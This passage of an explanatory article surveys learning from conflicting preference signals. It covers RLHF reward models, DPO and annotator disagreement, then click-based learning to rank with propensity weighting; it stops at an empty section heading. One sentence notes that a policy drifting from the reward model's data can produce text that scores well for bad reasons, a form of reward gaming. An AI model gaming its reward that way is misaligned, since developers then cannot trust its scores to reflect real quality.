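# Learning models from multiple and conflicting human preference signals

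## Preference signals and how they come to conflict

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that trains models on evidence of what people prefer. Search engines use it to order results, online shops use it to recommend products, and AI companies use it to turn a raw language model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions. The evidence often conflicts. Two people may disagree about the same answer, or one person may change their mind about it within days. A search engine still has to rank one result first despite such conflicts.

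A preference signal is any observation that developers take as evidence of what a person prefers. Some signals are explicit feedback, which a person gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-up. Others are implicit feedback, which is behaviour from which developers infer an unstated preference. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives time spent on a page, a closed tab and a question the user has to repeat as examples of implicit feedback.

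The most common explicit signal in language-model training is the comparison, a judgement that one item or response is better than another. Judging is easier than writing, since most people can say which of two poems they prefer even though few can write a good one. Annotators usually answer on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but training often uses only which response they preferred and ignores how strongly they preferred it.

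A ranking orders several items from best to worst. A search engine shows users a ranking, while a language model writes a single response. The model's policy assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and the model draws one at random according to those probabilities. The usual way to get a policy from comparisons is through a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number for how good the response is.

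### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response a score r, and the chance that a judge picks A over B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A's score is higher by 1, A is preferred about 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 raises this to about 88%. Scores of 5 and 4 give the same probability as scores of 1 and 0, because only the difference matters. A higher score therefore doesn't show that an answer is correct, since the better of two wrong answers also gets the higher score.

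The formula allows for disagreement only as random variation in the choices of judges who all share the same underlying scores. Under this assumption, the 27% who pick B have the same taste as everyone else and picked B by chance.

### From scores to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to apply such scores to a language model. Developers start with a model that already follows instructions, then take three steps.

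They collect comparisons: the model writes two responses to each prompt and an annotator picks one. Next they fit the reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. For each comparison, training tries to reduce the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big)$$

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen response, y_r the rejected one, and σ the Bradley–Terry curve above. The loss is about 0.31 when the chosen response leads by 1 and about 1.31 when it trails by 1, so training pushes the scores towards the order the annotators gave. Finally they train the policy. The model answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely.

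That last step needs a brake. The reward model is reliable only for responses like the ones it trained on, and a policy that drifts far from those can end up producing text that scores well for bad reasons. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's probabilities away from those of the model it started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

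Here π is the new policy and π_ref is the old one. To compute the KL divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref, then average over responses sampled from π. The divergence is zero when the two policies match, and β sets how heavily it is penalized.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

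The new policy is proportional to the old one times exp(reward/β), and Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. For example, if there are two possible responses, A and B, the old policy gives each of them 50%, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's, then with β = 1 the new policy gives A 73% of the time, the same as the share of annotators who picked it. With β = 0.5 it gives A 88% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.99%, even though only 73% of annotators picked A.

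Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which is infeasible to compute, so RLHF approaches the solution by trial and error. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO; Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) rearranged the solution so that a response's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison. Putting that expression into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO still makes the Bradley–Terry assumption, so conflicting comparisons are as much a problem for it as for RLHF.

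Lambert describes RLHF today as one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference training covers much of what has no correct answer to check against, including tone, length and taste.

### Where the conflict comes from

The most familiar source of conflict is that different people want different things. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined the individual votes behind two datasets of comparisons. Preferences diverged on 39% of the 10,000 pairs of responses in MultiPref, which had four annotators per pair, and on 24% of the 12,000 pairs in HelpSteer2, which had three to five. Outright clashes, where each response had an annotator who found it significantly better, were rarer, at 11% and 15%.

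The team then examined samples of the disputed pairs to find out why. The most common reason was length. For a question about whether gold or silver makes a better gift necklace, one response had 356 words and the other had 53, and a reader could sensibly prefer either. Errors in the responses played a part in only 14% of the disputed MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones. These shares are rough, since three of the researchers sorted the pairs by hand and agreed only moderately (a kappa just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, errors would have to be far more common to explain most of the disagreement.

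People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember their users, participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later and picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". The latter is close to the 50% expected by chance, though it comes from only 29 comparisons. If every pair were equally close and the two sittings independent, 68% agreement would roughly correspond to people favouring one answer with 80% probability each time.

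Annotators also contradict themselves in cases that aren't close calls. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) describes an annotator who rated the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. The paper calls this a non-attitude, survey researchers' term for an answer from someone who has no opinion but has to give one. Of 44 cases in one dataset where an annotator had scored identical text at least 15 points apart, the paper classes 25 as non-attitudes. Another 14 looked like opinions made up on the spot. For example, one annotator scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, depending on what the annotator had in mind at the time.

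Raters may also apply different criteria while wanting much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that when three people judge which answer is more "helpful", one may look for information, another for emotional support and another for something to act on. In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues give the example of someone whose friend has shared a conspiracy theory. One response advises explaining calmly why the theory is wrong and offering sources, while the other advises asking questions and not arguing. A rater who thinks about truthfulness picks the first, a rater who thinks about avoiding harm picks the second, and a rater who considers both may be unable to choose.

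Developers sometimes create this conflict themselves. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) discusses a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators compared some responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on the merged data has no input indicating which criterion the annotator used.

Finally, different feedback channels can favor different answers even for one person and one question. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep the deposit. She gives a thumbs-up to a warm answer that takes her side, but copies a drier one into her letter. A housing lawyer rates both below a third answer, which told her to check a clause in the lease. None of these signals is a mistake, since the thumbs-up records what pleased her, the copying shows what she could use, and the lawyer's rating shows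 what was correct.

The format of a question can be enough to make preference signals conflict. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B and yet give B the higher rating. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) measures feedback consistency, which is whether the order implied by the ratings of two responses matches the order from a direct comparison. Judgments by language models are another preference signal, and they can conflict with people's own. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model that could see the participant's stored memories picked the same answer as the participant in just under 60% of cases, even though the test used only pairs where the person had a clear favourite. It also chose the personalised answer much more often than people did.

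### Why the source matters

*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among annotators, separates random from systematic variation because a model can learn only the systematic kind. Averaging works when the variation is random. If each rater independently has a 73% chance of picking the better response, a majority vote of three raters is right 82% of the time and a vote of nine is right 93% of the time, and accuracy approaches 100% as more raters are added.

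In a town where 73% of people want short answers, 27% want long ones, and nobody votes by mistake, the comparisons again come out 73 to 27, and the Bradley–Terry formula again gives a gap of 1. Asking more people only measures the 73% more precisely. A developer can't distinguish the town from the careless raters using only anonymous votes on that pair. To do so, the developer has to know who cast which vote, or ask the same people the same question twice.

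Siththaranjan and colleagues call the missing information hidden context: anything that affects a judgement but that the reward model does not receive. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most users would sooner read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority gains a little, and the students who needed the grant lose a great deal. Comparisons record which way each person leans and not how much is at stake for them, so the fitted scores cannot weigh the one against the other. (What the scores do track, the same paper proves, is the Borda count, each response's average rate of winning.)

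Many teams discard still more information by taking a majority vote among annotators before training, so a three-to-one split gets the same label as a unanimous vote. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained on these labels favoured one response about as strongly when annotators had disagreed as when they had agreed, and that training on every individual vote did not fix the problem.

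One person's inconsistency is not always harmless random noise, either. In a dataset of harm ratings examined by Ghafouri and colleagues, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful, on a 100-point scale, than the more consistent half. Averaging over everyone therefore gives a lower harm rating than the more consistent half's average. The gap may arise partly because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and it does not show which half is more accurate. Still, errors scattered evenly around a shared opinion would not produce such a gap.

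Defenders of current practice can reply that such effects are small, or that a richer statistical model of the raters would account for them. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, and concede that nobody has yet shown that filtering or reweighting annotators by consistency makes a better reward model. But they argue that the cases call for different repairs. A rating with no opinion behind it should count for little or nothing, while a real difference in taste is worth keeping, perhaps by serving the groups differently. If raters interpret "helpful" in different ways, the question should be rewritten. Repeating the test will not expose this problem, because someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every consistency check.

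When signals from different channels conflict, someone has to decide, before choosing a statistical method, whether the model should aim at what pleases users, what they use or what an expert would approve. Averaging the three signals does not measure any of these. Implicit signals pose an earlier problem, because a copied answer or a click on a search result is not in itself a judgement that one thing is better than another.

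## Reading search clicks as comparisons between results

Learning to rank means training a function that orders items, usually search results for a query. Search engines have few explicit ratings to train on, because most users won't bother to give them, but they have an almost unlimited supply of clicks. Counting each clicked page as relevant to the query is unreliable, because users can click only on what they have seen, and they mostly see the top of the list.

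Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, describes a search engine for Carnegie Mellon's computer science pages that had three ranking methods. People who judged the rankings found them substantially different in quality, yet the average position of a clicked link was almost the same for all three (6.26, 6.18 and 6.04). Users had clicked the most promising links among the top results, regardless of how good those results were overall.

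For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues had students at Cornell search with Google and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. *Minimally Invasive Randomization for Collecting Unbiased Preferences from Clickthrough Logs* (Radlinski and Joachims, 2006) reports the clicks on the swapped results. When the upper result was more relevant, students clicked on it 16 times out of 28 and on the lower one twice. When the lower result was more relevant, they still clicked on the upper one 12 times out of 36 and on the lower one 9 times.

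Another group saw Google's results in reverse order. These students clicked further down the page, at an average position of 4.03 instead of 2.66, and less often, at 0.64 clicks per query instead of 0.80. So they did react to relevance, but their clicks also depended on a result's position and the quality of the results around it. A click is therefore poor evidence that a page is relevant, but better evidence that it is more relevant than one the user saw and skipped.

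### Combining several rankings

The comparative reading is older than the Cornell experiment. *Learning to Order Things* (Cohen, Schapire and Singer, 1999) illustrates it with a user who looks at a list of messages in an inbox and opens the third one first. The message may not be urgent, but it probably should have been ranked above the others.

Their method starts from several existing rankings, which they call experts, such as the result lists of different search engines. For any two items u and v, R_i(u, v) is 1 if expert i places u above v, 0 if it places u below v, and ½ if it does not rank them. A weighted average combines the experts:

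$$\mathrm{PREF}(u,v) = \sum_i w_i R_i(u,v)$$

Feedback arrives as pairs of the form "u should be above v". After each round, the method multiplies every expert's weight by β^loss, where the loss is the share of those pairs the expert got wrong and β is a constant between 0 and 1. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if β = 0.5 and two equally weighted experts get 20% and 80% of the pairs wrong, their weights after one round are about 0.60 and 0.40. Cohen and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the combination's total loss is not much higher than the best single expert's.

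The combined preferences may still conflict. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, every possible order contradicts at least one of the three. Cohen and colleagues accept such cycles and look for the order that agrees with as much of the weighted preference as possible. Finding the best one is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always works. They settle for a shortcut: put first the item with the largest total preference for it minus the total against it, remove that item, and repeat. This always achieves at least half of the best possible agreement. (The item that comes first is the one with the highest Borda count, with the weighted experts as voters.)

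They also tried learning from simulated clicks. They assumed that a user looking for a researcher's home page would click on the right page and prefer it to everything above it. Real users would have made mistakes that the simulated ones did not. In 210 such searches, the system trained on these clicks put the right page first 93 times, compared with 114 times when trained on complete relevance judgements and 89 times for a plain search for the person's name. The average position of the right page was 4.9 with either kind of training and 7.7 with the plain search.

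RankBoost, an algorithm first presented in 1998, avoids the cycles by learning one score per item, since an order based on scores cannot be circular. In *An Efficient Boosting Algorithm for Combining Preferences*, Freund, Iyer and colleagues (2003) build the score in rounds. Each round adds a crude ranking that only splits the items into two groups, such as the pages in one engine's top ten and all the rest. The algorithm then gives more weight to the pairs that this ranking put in the wrong order and less to those it got right, so the next round concentrates on the remaining mistakes.

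One of their formulas for the weight of a crude ranking is

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{W_{\text{right}}}{W_{\text{wrong}}}$$

where the two W's are the total importance of the pairs it ordered rightly and wrongly. If it gets 60% right and 20% wrong and ties the rest, α is about 0.55. Relative to the pairs it got right, each pair it got wrong then counts three times as much as before.

When feedback comes from several sources, RankBoost adds it up, and the developer can give some sources more weight. If three people rank A above B and one ranks B above A, the sum is two votes for A, the same as if only two people had voted and both had preferred A.

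### From a click to a training constraint

Joachims then used real clicks. His rule, now usually called "click over skip above", assumes that users read from the top down, so a user who clicks on a result has already seen everything above it. The rule infers that the user prefers the clicked result to every higher result that they did not click.

Take a page with results 1 to 5, on which a user clicks on 3 and 5. The rule gives five comparisons:

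- 3 beats 1
- 3 beats 2
- 5 beats 1
- 5 beats 2
- 5 beats 4

It gives no order between results 3 and 5, because the user clicked both, or among results 1, 2 and 4, because the user skipped all three. It leaves out results below 5, since the user may never have looked at them.

To learn from these comparisons, Joachims describes each page d by a list of features Φ(q, d) that depend on the query q. They include its position in other search engines, the overlap between the query and the page's title, and the length of its address. The page's score is a weighted sum of the features, w·Φ(q, d), and training has to find the weights w. The comparison "5 beats 4" becomes the constraint

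$$w\cdot\Phi(q,d_5) \;\ge\; w\cdot\Phi(q,d_4) + 1 - \xi_{5,4}, \qquad \xi_{5,4}\ge 0$$

The winner should lead by at least 1, and the slack ξ measures how far it falls short. If page 5 leads by 0.6, the slack is 0.4. If it trails by 0.5, the slack is 1.5. Training minimizes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w\cdot w + C\sum \xi$$

where the first term keeps the weights small and C sets how much the shortfalls matter. Joachims called the method a ranking support vector machine. An ordinary support vector machine separates two classes of examples by the widest possible gap, and his version does the same with the differences between two pages' features.

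Slack lets training go ahead when comparisons contradict each other, but it also settles who wins. Suppose 73 comparisons put A above B, 27 put B above A, and training can set the gap g between the two scores freely. For g between −1 and 1 the total slack is

$$73(1-g) + 27(1+g) = 100 - 46g$$

This falls until g reaches 1 and rises after that, so the best gap is 1. Splits of 51–49 and 99–1 also give a gap of 1, although in practice the gaps vary somewhat because pages share features and the first term shrinks the weights. The ranking support vector machine keeps the majority's order but loses the size of the majority, which matters little when the scores only have to sort a list. The reward-model loss described earlier also works on score gaps, but under the Bradley–Terry model the gap grows with the majority.

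### How often the comparisons are right

The main test of the rule comes from Radlinski and Joachims (2005), in *Query Chains*. They first needed to know what users look at, and drew on an eye-tracking study in which 36 students used Google to answer ten questions. Five asked for a particular web page, such as the home page of Michael Jordan the statistician, and five for a fact, such as where New York's tallest mountain is. (Joachims and colleagues, describing what appears to be the same study, give 34 recruits and usable eye recordings for 29.)

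Students generally read from the top down. They looked at the first two results about equally often but clicked far more on the first, and they usually looked at one result below the one they clicked.

The assumption that users see everything above a click is only roughly true. According to Joachims and colleagues, students who clicked on the third result had looked at the second in 83% of cases and at the first in 74%. Those who clicked on the fifth had looked at the fourth in 64% and at the first in 55%. The eye tracker missed some glances, but inferring that a user prefers the fifth result to the first is clearly less reliable than inferring that they prefer the third to the second.

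Students also rarely stopped at one query, averaging 2.2 per question. Radlinski and Joachims call such a series a query chain. A library user may search for "special collections" and then for "rare books", or type "Lexis Nexus" before finding the Lexis-Nexis database. If the user clicks a result of the later query, they would presumably have liked to see that page the first time. The clicked page is therefore preferred to the results of the earlier query, even if the earlier query never returned it.

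To check these inferences, the researchers recorded another 16 subjects under the same setup. Five judges then ranked all the pages from each chain by relevance to the question. The judges saw the pages in random order and without Google's summaries. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched a judge's preference, leaving out pairs the judge considered equal.

| Rule | Comparison drawn from the clicks | Agreement with judges |
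|---|---|---|
| Click over skip above | A clicked result beats the unclicked ones above it | 78.2% ± 5.6 |
| Click first over no-click second | The first result beats the second if the user clicked only on the first of the two | 63.4% ± 16.5 |
| Click over skip earlier query | A clicked result beats those the user skipped in an earlier query | 68.0% ± 8.4 |
| Click over top two of earlier query | A clicked result beats the top two of an earlier query that got no clicks | 84.5% ± 6.1 |

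The first two rows each cover two of the six rules, because Radlinski and Joachims also apply those comparisons to the previous query in the chain.

Two judges agreed with each other on 86.4% of the pairs where both had a preference, which is about the most one could hope for from clicks. The best query-chain rule comes close to that figure. It applies when someone leaves a results page without clicking, tries another query and then clicks, which is strong evidence that the first page was poor. When the researchers drew the same comparison from earlier queries that had received a click, agreement fell to 67.7%, with a margin of error so wide that this second rule may be no better than chance.

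These figures come from a few students answering set questions, most of which had a definite answer. They show that clicks can reveal which page better answers such a question, but the study wasn't designed to test what happens when two people type the same query and want different things. Pooling many users' clicks seems to help with careless clicks. *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2007) cites later work in which comparisons drawn from pooled clicks could be more accurate than those from single clicks.

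### Why the comparisons always oppose the ranking

Under the click-over-skip-above rule, a clicked result can only be preferred to results shown above it, so every comparison contradicts the order on the page, and more data cannot fix this. In the example, showing the results as 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 would satisfy all five comparisons. A learning algorithm that has access to each page's original position may therefore fit the comparisons most easily by reversing the list. The rule that prefers a clicked first result to an unclicked second one is the exception, but it yields far fewer comparisons and can only confirm the existing order.

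In *Query Chains*, Radlinski and Joachims block this solution with a further constraint. Each page has 28 yes-or-no features for its original position (in the top 1, the top 2, and so on up to the top 100), and each feature's weight must be at least some positive minimum. The original top result therefore starts with a lead of at least 28 times that minimum over a page from outside the top 100. Such a page can still reach first place through features that link it to particular query words, but only if enough clicks support the link. The constraint limits departures from the original ranking, much as the KL penalty in RLHF limits departures from the original model, but the preference for the old order comes from the developers rather than from any user.

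Their later paper changes the order of the results instead. Its algorithm, FairPairs, first tosses a coin to decide whether to group the results as (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) or as (2, 3), (4, 5), leaving result 1 alone. It then swaps the results in each pair with 50% probability. A click on the lower result of a pair counts as a vote for it over the upper one.

Suppose the coin picks the second grouping and the algorithm swaps only 4 and 5, so the user sees 1, 2, 3, 5, 4. Clicks on 3 and 5 give just one vote, for 3 over 2, because 5 is the upper result of its pair. If the algorithm had not swapped 4 and 5, the click on 5 would also have counted. Each member of a pair is in the lower place half the time, so position affects both equally, and either can win votes over the other. No result moves by more than one place.

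The votes favour the more relevant page under two assumptions. The first is that clicks depend on how relevant the pages are and not on which particular pages they are. For the second, write P(A|B) for the chance that a user clicks on A when it stands just below B. If A is the more relevant page, the difference between the two click rates splits into two parts:

$$P(A|B) - P(B|A) = \big[P(A|B) - P(B|B)\big] - \big[P(B|A) - P(B|B)\big]$$

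Here P(B|B) is the chance that a user clicks a page as good as B when the page above it is equally good. The first bracket is the effect of improving the lower page, and the second is the effect of improving the page above it. The second assumption is that the first effect is larger. If it is, A gets more votes than B.

Radlinski and Joachims tested this on a search engine for the arXiv collection of scientific papers, with 44,399 queries over about three months. They had no relevance judgements, so they sometimes moved the fiftieth result into the top eight and assumed it was worse than the results around it. Users clicked on it less than on an original top result in the same position. Users also clicked slightly more on a result when the one above it was better, perhaps because users who see a poor result give up, but this effect was much smaller than the effect of the result's own quality.

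With enough votes on every pair, a learner that minimizes errors will provably find the ideal ranking, if one exists. Where users want different things, there may be no single ideal ranking, and the votes only reflect which group clicks more. Someone who clicks on several results also casts several votes. Misleadingly attractive summaries can still win clicks, and the method can't compare results from different queries in a chain. An alternative, propensity weighting, leaves the page unchanged and corrects the clicks afterwards for the chance that users saw each result.

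### Letting two rankings compete on one page

Clicks can also show whether a newly trained ranking is better than the old one. Interleaving merges two rankings, A and B, into a single list so that, however far down users read, the numbers of top results they have seen from each differ by at most one. The ranking that goes first is chosen at random. If users have no preference between the rankings, they should click equally often on the top results of both. Comparing the average position of clicks under each ranking would not work, as the Carnegie Mellon figures showed.

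In an example from Joachims, a user searches for "support vector machine" and clicks on results 1, 3 and 7 of the merged list. The top seven results contain the top four from ranking A and the top four from ranking B, and both rankings have the same first result. All three clicks fall on A's top four (its first, second and fourth results), and only the click on the shared first result falls on B's top four, so the query counts as a win for A.

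He used this method to test his own system with about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund. After training on 260 queries, the learned ranking beat Google's on 29 queries and lost on 13. Another 46 queries were ties or received no clicks. The advantage was real for this small group, who had similar interests and often searched for scientific material.

Radlinski and Joachims ran the larger, live test of query chains on the Cornell University Library's web search, which covered about 13,500 pages. Their six rules extracted 120,134 comparisons from 9,949 queries and 7,429 clicks in the second half of 2004. Fewer than half of these comparisons, 45,610, came from the rules that ignore query chains. To find the chains, the researchers grouped queries that came from the same internet address within half an hour. This method was right for about 92% of pairs in a sample they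 had labelled by hand.

They then interleaved the rankings for real library users from December 2004 to February 2005, with about 1,200 queries for each comparison. The ranking trained with query chains beat the original on 392 queries (32%) and lost on 239 (20%), with no difference on the rest. It beat a ranking trained without chains on 17% of queries and lost on 13%. Both differences were statistically significant at over 99% confidence.

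Some of the improvement came from associations between words and pages that the original ranking could not have made. The new ranking put the Lexis-Nexis page first for the search "lexus", which had previously returned nothing. Users looking for the National Digital Library Foundation had kept skipping old meeting notes that mentioned "NDLF", and the new ranking moved those notes down, even though the engine had never indexed the foundation's own site.

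Developers with many candidate rankings can run such contests continually and show the winners more often, an approach known as dueling bandits. Either way, each query counts as one vote for a whole ranking. The old library ranking may have won its 239 queries because of stray clicks or because the new ranking served some people worse, and developers can't tell which from the vote count.

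## Correcting clicks for what users saw

Position bias is the tendency of higher-placed results to get more clicks regardless of their relevance. Click rules and random swaps handle this bias by using only some of the clicks, while propensity weighting keeps all of them and corrects for the bias.

The correction rests on the examination model, in which a user clicks on a result if they see it and find it relevant. The chance of seeing it depends only on its position k, and the chance of finding it relevant depends only on the query q and the page d:

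$$P(\text{click}\mid q,d,k) = \theta_k\, R_{q,d}$$

Here θ_k, the propensity of position k, is the chance that a user sees the result there, and R is the share of people typing the query who would find the page relevant. Suppose every user sees the first result and 20% see the fifth. A search engine shows page A first and page B fifth 100 times, and A gets 30 clicks while B gets 10. Only about 20 users saw B, and half of them clicked on it, compared with 30% of those who saw A, even though A got three times as many clicks.

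Inverse propensity weighting divides each click by the propensity of the position where it happened. A click on A counts as 1 and a click on B counts as 5. The weighted counts are 30 and 50, so B should rank above A.

### Why the weights work, and what they cost

Let c be 1 if the user clicks and 0 if not. The expected value of a weighted showing is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{c}{\theta_k}\right] = \frac{\theta_k\,R_{q,d}}{\theta_k} = R_{q,d}$$

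The propensity cancels, so the average over many showings approaches the page's relevance, whatever position the page was shown in. Statisticians call such an estimate unbiased. This result depends on the examination model and the propensities being right, and on every position having some chance of being seen. For example, if 40% of users actually see the fifth result, B's relevance is only 25% and A should stay on top.

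Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. The variance of a single weighted showing is R/θ − R², which is 0.21 for A and 2.25 for B. Over 100 showings, the standard error is about 4.6 for A's count and 15 for B's. If the true relevances are 30% and 50%, A will wrongly rank first roughly one time in ten. With 1,000 showings of each page, this almost never happens.

Weighted counts vary much more when propensities are very small. If only 1% of users see a position, each click there counts as 100. A page shown there 100 times that half of all users would find relevant should have a weighted count of 50 on average. In about 61% of such sets of 100 showings, it gets no clicks and a count of 0, and in the rest it gets 100 or more.

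Developers therefore often clip the propensities, replacing any value below a threshold with the threshold. A threshold of 0.1 limits the weight of a click to 10, so the expected count for this page falls from 50 to 5. Clipping reduces the noise but undercounts clicks on the pages that the old ranking placed lowest. In *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness*, Oosterhuis (2022) finds it surprising that most researchers in the field emphasise proofs of unbiasedness and then clip in their experiments.

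### Training a ranking on weighted clicks

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, built a training method on these weights. They score a ranking by adding up the positions of the relevant results, so a lower total is better. To estimate the total for a new ranking S from clicks on an old one, they compute

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{clicks}} \frac{\text{position of the clicked page in } S}{\theta_{\text{old position}}}$$

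where N is the number of queries. The sum needs only the clicks, so nobody has to work out whether a user skipped a page or never saw it. Queries don't have to repeat either, which matters when people search their own files and hardly ever type the same thing twice.

To minimize this total, they adapted the ranking support vector machine. They treat each click as a preference for the clicked page over every other candidate, whether ranked above or below it, and divide the slack by the click's propensity during training. With the numbers above, a click on the first result counts for the existing order with a weight of 1, and a click on the fifth counts against it with a weight of 5. Under "click over skip above", the click on the first result would have produced no comparison.

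Careless clicks do limited harm. Suppose users click on a fraction ε₊ of the relevant pages they see and a smaller fraction ε₋ of the irrelevant ones. The weighted average then approaches ε₋ + (ε₊ − ε₋)R. This increases with R, so the pages stay in the same order as long as both fractions are the same at every position.

The correction does not resolve disagreement between users, because R averages over everyone who types the query. If 60% of people searching for "jaguar" want the car and 40% want the animal, the best ranking by this measure puts every good page about the car above every page about the animal. Oosterhuis notes that such measures leave out diversity, since they add up the value of each page without regard to the others on the list. Correcting the clicks gives a more accurate count of the two groups, but the larger group's pages still rank first.

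### Where the propensities come from

Only the ratios between propensities matter, because multiplying them all by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. A developer can measure the ratios by randomly swapping the first result with a lower one. If the same pages get 30 clicks per 100 showings in first place and 6 in fifth, the fifth position's propensity is 20% of the first's. But the swaps give some users a worse result at the top.

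Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, showed how to get the same information from existing logs. Companies often run several rankers side by side or replace one with another. If one ranker puts a page second and another puts it fifth, and chance decides which ranker a user gets, the log already contains a swap. The method collects such cases for every pair of positions, adjusts for how often each ranker ran, and compares the click rates.

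Each ranker must receive the same mix of queries, which an A/B test ensures by assigning users at random. Rankers that ran one after the other may have served different kinds of searches, especially if one ran over Christmas. Agarwal and colleagues report that their estimates on arXiv's full-text search and on Google Drive were better than those from earlier methods. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (2018) extends the approach to propensities that vary with the context of the search.

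Another option is to fit relevance and propensities to the log together, but the log may not contain enough information to separate them. A click rate of 0.4 could come from a position that 80% of users see and a page that half of them find relevant (0.8 × 0.5), or the other way round (0.5 × 0.8). Oosterhuis gives an example with four pages and two rankings:

| Position | First ranking | Click rate | Second ranking | Click rate |
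|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.90 | B | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | 0.64 | A | 0.72 |
| 3 | C | 0.40 | D | 0.20 |
| 4 | D | 0.05 | C | 0.10 |

A and B change places, and both get 80% as many clicks in second place as in first. If every user sees the first result, A's relevance is 0.9 and B's is 0.8. C and D also change places, but neither ever appears in the top two, so their clicks show only that C is twice as relevant as D and that users see the third position four times as often as the fourth.

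C's relevance could be 0.5, with 80% of users seeing the third position, or it could be 1, with 40% seeing it. In the first case C belongs below A and B, and in the second it belongs at the top. More clicks on these two rankings cannot settle which is true, but showing C in one of the top two positions would.

*Unidentified and Confounded?* (Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke, 2025) studies when this problem arises in two-tower models, which are common in industry. One neural network scores the content of a page and another scores its position. The model adds the two scores to predict clicks, and the search engine later ranks pages by the content score alone. To separate the two scores, the model needs pages that were shown in more than one position, and these pages have to link all the positions, directly or through other positions. The paper proves that similar pages can link positions in much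 the same way as identical ones, provided that small differences between pages cause only small differences in the content score.

In simulations with a million search sessions, content-based models recovered the true position effects even when the ranker never varied its order, but a model with a separate relevance value for every page and query could not.

They also investigated why, in earlier work, two-tower models got worse as the ranker that had collected the clicks got better. They proved that this ranker's quality makes no difference if relevance and position can be separated in the log and the model can represent how users really click. But if the old ranker used information that the new model lacks, such as an undocumented business rule, the new model's estimate of the position effect wrongly includes some of the promoted pages' extra relevance.

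To test this, Hager and colleagues hid 36 of 136 page features from the new model. The estimated position effects were wrong even with fully random rankings, and the error grew as the rankings became less random. Weighting each example by how rarely its page appeared in the position where it was shown reduced the extra error, but only if the old ranker had varied the order of pages.

### What the correction achieved

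Joachims and colleagues first tested propensity weighting on simulated clicks. They used Yahoo queries whose results people had rated, and assumed that the chance of seeing a result was 1 divided by its position. The simulated users also clicked on 10% of the irrelevant results they saw, and these clicks made up about a third of the total.

As the number of clicks grew, the weighted method approached the performance of a ranker trained on all the human ratings, while the unweighted method barely improved. With few clicks, the unweighted method did better because its estimates were less noisy. The researchers also tested the method with wrong propensities. Overestimating how many users saw the lower positions did little harm, but underestimating it could do a lot of harm because it gives a few clicks enormous weights.

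They then trained on real clicks from a search engine for scientific articles. They estimated the propensities from a week of random swaps, and the estimates fell to about 0.12 at the lowest positions. Three weeks of ordinary use provided about 7,200 clicks for training. In interleaved comparisons with real users, the weighted ranking beat the engine's hand-tuned ranking on 87 queries and lost on 48, with 83 ties. It also beat a ranking trained on the same clicks without weights, by 95 to 60 with 102 ties, which suggests that the weighting contributed to the gain. Both differences were statistically significant, but the experiment covered only one specialised search engine.

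### When users trust the top result

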